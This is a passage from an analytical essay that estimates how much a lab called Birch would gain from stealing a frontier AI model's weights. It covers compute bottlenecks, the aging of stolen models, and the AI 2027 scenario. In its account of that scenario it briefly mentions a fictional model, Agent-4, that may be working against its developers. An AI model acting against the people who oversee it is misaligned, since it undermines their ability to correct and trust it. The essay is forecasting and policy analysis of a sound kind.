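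Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff in those years. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, labour and computing power must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. The first estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in the price of labour relative to compute went with about 2.6% more computing power per employee.

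For their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model, instead of its raw computing power. Models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. The estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra compute.

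The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and experiments used the other 90%, which would make research compute nine times training compute. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it could distort both if the true ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. They also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper, which calls the pair's findings inconclusive.

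A more general formula shows what different values of σ would mean for Birch:

research speed = [0.45 × (compute)^ρ + 0.55 × (labour)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table uses the same nine months of research and an uplift of 2.0 from the fallback model. The 0.7 figure is an estimate for American manufacturing that Epoch AI once used in this debate, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

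| σ | Months saved if the stolen model's uplift is 2.8 | Months saved if it is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (easy to substitute) | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.7 (manufacturing) | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| 0 (no substitution) | 0 | 0 |

For a modest gap, the dispute changes the answer by only about two weeks unless σ is close to zero. A σ that low is hard to reconcile with METR's tentative guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

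But the dispute matters more if Birch is short of chips. Suppose the 0.45 and 0.55 describe a well-supplied American lab, and Birch has a tenth as much compute per researcher. With σ at 0.7, the theft would save Birch 0.7 months, compared with 1.3 if it had as much compute per researcher as the American lab. Greenblatt's formula gives 1.5 months in both cases, because the benefit of faster staff in that formula doesn't depend on how many chips they share. That seems too optimistic if Birch already had almost as many good ideas for experiments as it could run.

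### The case for a strong compute bottleneck

The basic argument is that machine learning is an experimental science. Even very clever researchers can't work out in advance which ideas will succeed, so they have to run tests, which take chips and time. As the easy discoveries run out, each new one takes more tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

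The tests may also have to get bigger, because improvements found in small models may not carry over to large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* identifies whether they do as a key point of disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which pre-training methods improved 2.5-fold a year at the size of frontier models but only 1.5-fold at small sizes. If some of the best ideas work only in large models, a lab with few chips could miss them, however many assistants it has.

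Limited compute could then cancel most of the gain from faster staff. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill put the exponent on compute in research output at about two-thirds. That cuts their estimate of the returns to research to about a third of what it was, which is too low for AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips.

### The case against it

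Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, replies that researchers need experiments, and that they can run more of them on the same chips. When a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many tests at that level. Tests close to the size of the best models haven't become more plentiful, but Forethought doubts that progress depends on them. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so there has been room for fewer and fewer such tests. If progress depended on them, it should already have slowed down.

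Forethought also objects that a low σ implies too low a ceiling on the speed of AI software progress. With a σ of about 0.7 and equal weights for labour and compute, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times as fast. Forethought finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible, because such researchers could design better tests, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the software. It acknowledges that this is a judgement, and a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

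In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the same total compute as today's labs but fewer researchers and much less time to work. They argue that if you expect this company to make much less progress, you should expect one with many fast automated researchers to make much more. The argument is persuasive about the slower company, but a lab might make much less progress after losing staff and still gain little from adding more researchers than its chips can keep busy.

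Better judgement about experiments may be the best way to ease the bottleneck, and it is the only one that has been measured directly. On the recent trend that Jaffe and Sherburn found, a fallback model three months behind the stolen one would need about twice as much chip time to get the same result. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the effective compute makes research 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. That would save Birch 2.4 months, more than it gets from raising its uplift from 2.0 to 2.8.

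Birch shouldn't simply add the 2.4 months to the earlier 1.5, because the uplift may already include some of the benefit of better choices. The 2.4 is also likely too high, because it is based on the models making all the choices, and Birch's researchers would presumably overrule the fallback's worst ideas.

Much of this debate is about whether AI could improve itself at an ever-increasing pace. Forethought concludes that bottlenecks probably wouldn't matter much until AI research labour had grown by several factors of ten. For a gap as small as the one between 2.0 and 2.8, the exponent and the chips needed to run the stolen model matter more than whether there is a ceiling at some much higher level.

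Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer economic model, leaves the role of experiment compute to future research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams inside a lab random amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

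## Does one theft keep helping over several generations?

The savings estimated so far, about 1.5 months, or a little over two with better training data, are for a single successor. Birch will want to build more models after that one. By then the stolen model will be out of date, so any further benefit has to come from having the first successor early.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

Suppose Birch is seven months behind the frontier, roughly the average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023, when it steals the developer's best model. If both companies keep improving at the same pace, Birch's own models would have matched the stolen one in seven months without the theft. Open models, about four months behind the frontier, would match it sooner.

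The advantage shrinks from the first day. After a month, the stolen model is six months ahead of Birch's own best model, and after two months it is five months ahead. If the benefit at any moment is proportional to this lead, Birch gets three-quarters of the total benefit in the first half of the seven months. If Birch spent the first month getting the model to work with its own code and chips, it would lose about 27% of the total (1 − (6/7)²).

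Birch can train the stolen model further so that it becomes outdated more slowly. But the developer is also training its own copy further, and it has the original training method.

### What is left when the successor arrives

Suppose the theft lets Birch finish the successor in month 10 instead of month 12. Birch's own smaller releases would have overtaken the stolen model by then. The successor is as good as the model the developer had in month 5, so Birch is five months behind instead of seven.

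If each later model takes 12 months as usual, the next two arrive in months 22 and 34 instead of 24 and 36. Birch stays two months ahead of where it would have been, but the head start doesn't grow.

The head start from a theft could also fade, because a company behind the frontier depends on things that arrive on dates it doesn't control, such as new chips, published papers, open models and leaked ideas. If Birch starts its next model two months early, fewer of these will be available. If it loses half of its head start with each generation, the two months become one month for the second model and two weeks for the third.

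The steady seven-month gap between Chinese and American companies suggests that the benefit of a theft is likely to fade somewhat. Chinese companies have kept up this well with far fewer chips, which is easier to explain if much of their progress comes from copying the leaders' latest work. A company that relies on copying may shorten its usual lag once through theft, then have to wait for something new to copy.

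### When each generation speeds up the next

Now suppose every new model is good enough at research to cut the time needed for the next one by a quarter. Without the theft, Birch's next four models take 12, 9, 6.75 and 5.1 months. With the theft, the first takes 10 months. The others take as long as before because they get the same help, only sooner, so the head start is still two months.

But a two-month gain matters more when progress is faster. In the table, the developer follows the same accelerating schedule as Birch, seven months ahead without the theft and five months ahead after it. The last two columns give the developer's lead, in generations, when Birch finishes each model.

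| Birch's model | Months to build without the theft | Developer's lead without the theft | Developer's lead with the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Second | 9 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Third | 6.75 | 1.51 | 0.99 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 2.17 | 1.42 |

The theft narrows the gap by about a fifth of a generation at the first model and three-quarters of a generation at the fourth, but the developer's lead more than doubles even with the theft. Acceleration makes Birch's head start more valuable, but it helps the developer even more. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, similarly expects that a lead in AI that speeds up research will compound, and thinks this will give American companies a reason to improve their security.

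The schedule can't keep shortening indefinitely, because training runs take time. The loop also requires Birch's successor to be the best research assistant available to Birch. If Birch is five months behind and open models are four months behind, an open model is the better assistant, and finishing the successor early doesn't speed up the next one. The head start could grow beyond two months only if the theft changed something besides the model, for instance by impressing investors who then paid for more chips.

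### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, is the fullest published account of a theft like this. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. In early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with its model Agent-1 than it would without AI. According to the scenario, stealing Agent-1's weights could speed up China's research by "nearly 50%".

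A later *AI 2027* footnote on DeepCent's hardware suggests a reason for the word "nearly". DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, spread over more chips of lower average quality and several different types. This makes its training code slower and more likely to fail, so a thief with such chips would get a bit less out of the same model.

The 50% speedup covers only better algorithms, which the scenario treats as about half of AI progress, so overall progress would be about 25% faster. It is also measured against having no AI. DeepCent's gain would be even smaller, because it could fall back on other models. In the same period, several companies have models at least as good as Agent-1's predecessor, one of them open, and OpenBrain soon starts selling Agent-1.

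By mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China's leaders have to decide when to steal an OpenBrain model. They think they can probably do it only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They could take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain becoming too secure to steal from.

Some arithmetic with the scenario's own numbers favours waiting. Agent-1 adds half a month of extra research every month. If DeepCent's own models catch up with it after six months, the theft is worth at most three months of research. Agent-2, which OpenBrain has by January 2027, triples the pace of algorithmic progress, so it adds two months of research every month and passes that total in six weeks. If it also stays useful for six months, it is worth 12 months of research, four times as much as Agent-1. Waiting is then the better choice as long as the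 later theft has more than a one in four chance of success. (These gains, too, are relative to no AI.)

China waits and steals Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain notices, and the US president retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage to DeepCent. DeepCent uses Agent-2 to fix its hardware problems, and within about a month it uses its chips almost as efficiently as American companies use theirs. But OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March, so the stolen model is the best in the world for only about a month after the theft.

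By August, DeepCent has trained Agent-2 further and is two months behind OpenBrain. AI multiplies the speed of DeepCent's algorithmic progress by 10 and OpenBrain's by 25. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, which fits a two-month lag. The scenario attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to its lack of computing power. Greenblatt's formula is roughly consistent with this. When AI does most of the research, halving the number of chips halves both the labour and the number of experiments, which halves the speed.

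DeepCent is now two months behind OpenBrain instead of six, but the gap is larger when measured in research. Six months of OpenBrain's progress in 2026, at 1.5 times the unaided pace, was worth nine months of unaided research. Two months at 10 to 25 times the unaided pace is worth 20 to 50 months. In the scenario, DeepCent will have to train its own models from now on, and the gap is expected to grow, partly because the US has tightened its chip controls again.

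The stolen weights are only part of the reason the lag is as short as two months. Until August, a spy inside OpenBrain was also passing on its algorithmic secrets, including the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. A real rival without those secrets would probably be further behind.

### Critics and revisions

This is a detailed fictional scenario, and each added detail makes it less likely to come true as written. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, accepted this trade-off in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the aim was to make the scenario as plausible as possible at that level of detail, because a specific hypothesis can be useful even if it is unlikely.

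Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the scenario's timeline models, built their own, and concluded that AI able to replace the best programmers would take longer to arrive than the scenario predicted. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures on the labs, and government intervention to slow progress. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

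The critic SE Gyges raises a different objection in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, complaining that an arms race with a Chinese company drives the plot while every American competitor of OpenAI (Gyges's reading of OpenBrain) disappears. Those competitors matter here because a thief must pass them too, not just the company it robbed, to take the lead. The scenario does mention other American companies and puts them three to nine months behind OpenBrain. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the leading American company's actual lead over its nearest competitors was only zero to two months.

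The team's own forecasts have moved back and forth:

- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%.
- In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made their forecasts slightly earlier again, and began using estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers.
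- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, found that the 1.7-fold speed-up implied by METR's report on Anthropic put the real world five months ahead of the scenario.

The November result surprised them. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by then was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now think an AI that can replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

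If they are right, a model stolen next year would become outdated much faster than the one in the seven-month example, since the developer would replace it sooner. But each month of head start would be worth more. Lifland and colleagues also think that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a model, and maybe the weights. With both, a thief could train its own improved version without having to work out a training method, which the weights alone don't provide. The recipe would also become outdated over time.

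### Catching up is not overtaking

When Birch gets its copy, the developer still has the same model, along with more experience using it and usually a better model in training. The developer also has more chips, so it can run more copies. The theft therefore removes one of Birch's disadvantages without putting it ahead of the developer.

Epoch AI also distinguishes between catching up and overtaking for companies with little computing power. Copying the leaders' methods or training on their outputs mostly helps these companies catch up. They have a chance to get ahead only if they find new methods faster than the leaders. Even a company that learned a competitor's methods on the day a model came out would need about three months for its own training run, while the competitor kept advancing. Stealing the weights lets Birch skip this wait for the stolen model, but not for its successor.

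Catching up could still make it easier to overtake later, as Epoch AI points out. How long that takes depends on how much faster than the developer Birch can go:

months to draw level = months behind ÷ (Birch's speed ÷ developer's speed − 1)

If Birch is five months behind and goes 20% faster, it will take 25 months to catch up. If it goes at the same speed, it will never catch up, and if it is slower, the gap will grow.

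Birch could be faster if it had more computing power. In Greenblatt's formula, a company with 1.5 times as much computing power for experiments as another is 20% faster if their staff are equally productive. Birch would therefore need 1.5 times as much as the developer to catch up in about two years, and Chinese companies currently have far less than American ones. A government could pool its country's chips, as China does in *AI 2027*, but DeepCent still ends up with half as many as OpenBrain. The other side's government could do the same. In the scenario, the White House plans to give OpenBrain other American companies' data centres, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

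Better ideas are another way. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of chips pushes companies to find efficient methods, and that a risky training run that fails costs them less because their runs are smaller. DeepSeek invented GRPO, for example. But OpenAI and Google produced many of the biggest advances, including modern language models and reasoning models. They can afford more experiments and higher salaries. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

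A stolen model does little to change this, because the developer can ask its own copy for ideas too. Birch's only real advantage is that it can combine the stolen model with any secrets of its own, while the developer has only its own work. If Birch already had a better training method but lacked good data or a good grader, the theft might let it pull ahead. But Epoch AI expects leading labs to copy methods from their followers too, especially from those that publish their models.

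Finally, the developer might slow down. If it stopped improving its models, Birch would catch up in five months, compared with seven without the theft. If the developer slowed to half speed, for instance by moving half its chips to safety work, Birch would need ten months at its old pace. In the scenario, OpenBrain faces this choice in October 2027. Some of its researchers want to stop using Agent-4 because it may be working against them, while others argue that a pause could give China the lead, since DeepCent is only two months behind.

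Harjas (2026) shares this concern in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, arguing that if China stole an AI that could do research better than people, it would "erase America's advantage", and American labs would have no lead left to use for making their models safe. This is right about the day of the theft, when both sides would have the same model. But if the developer had twice as many chips, it could rebuild a lead by continuing at full speed, though it would lose that lead if it paused for long. If it paused alone, an American competitor only a month or two behind might well be the first to overtake it.
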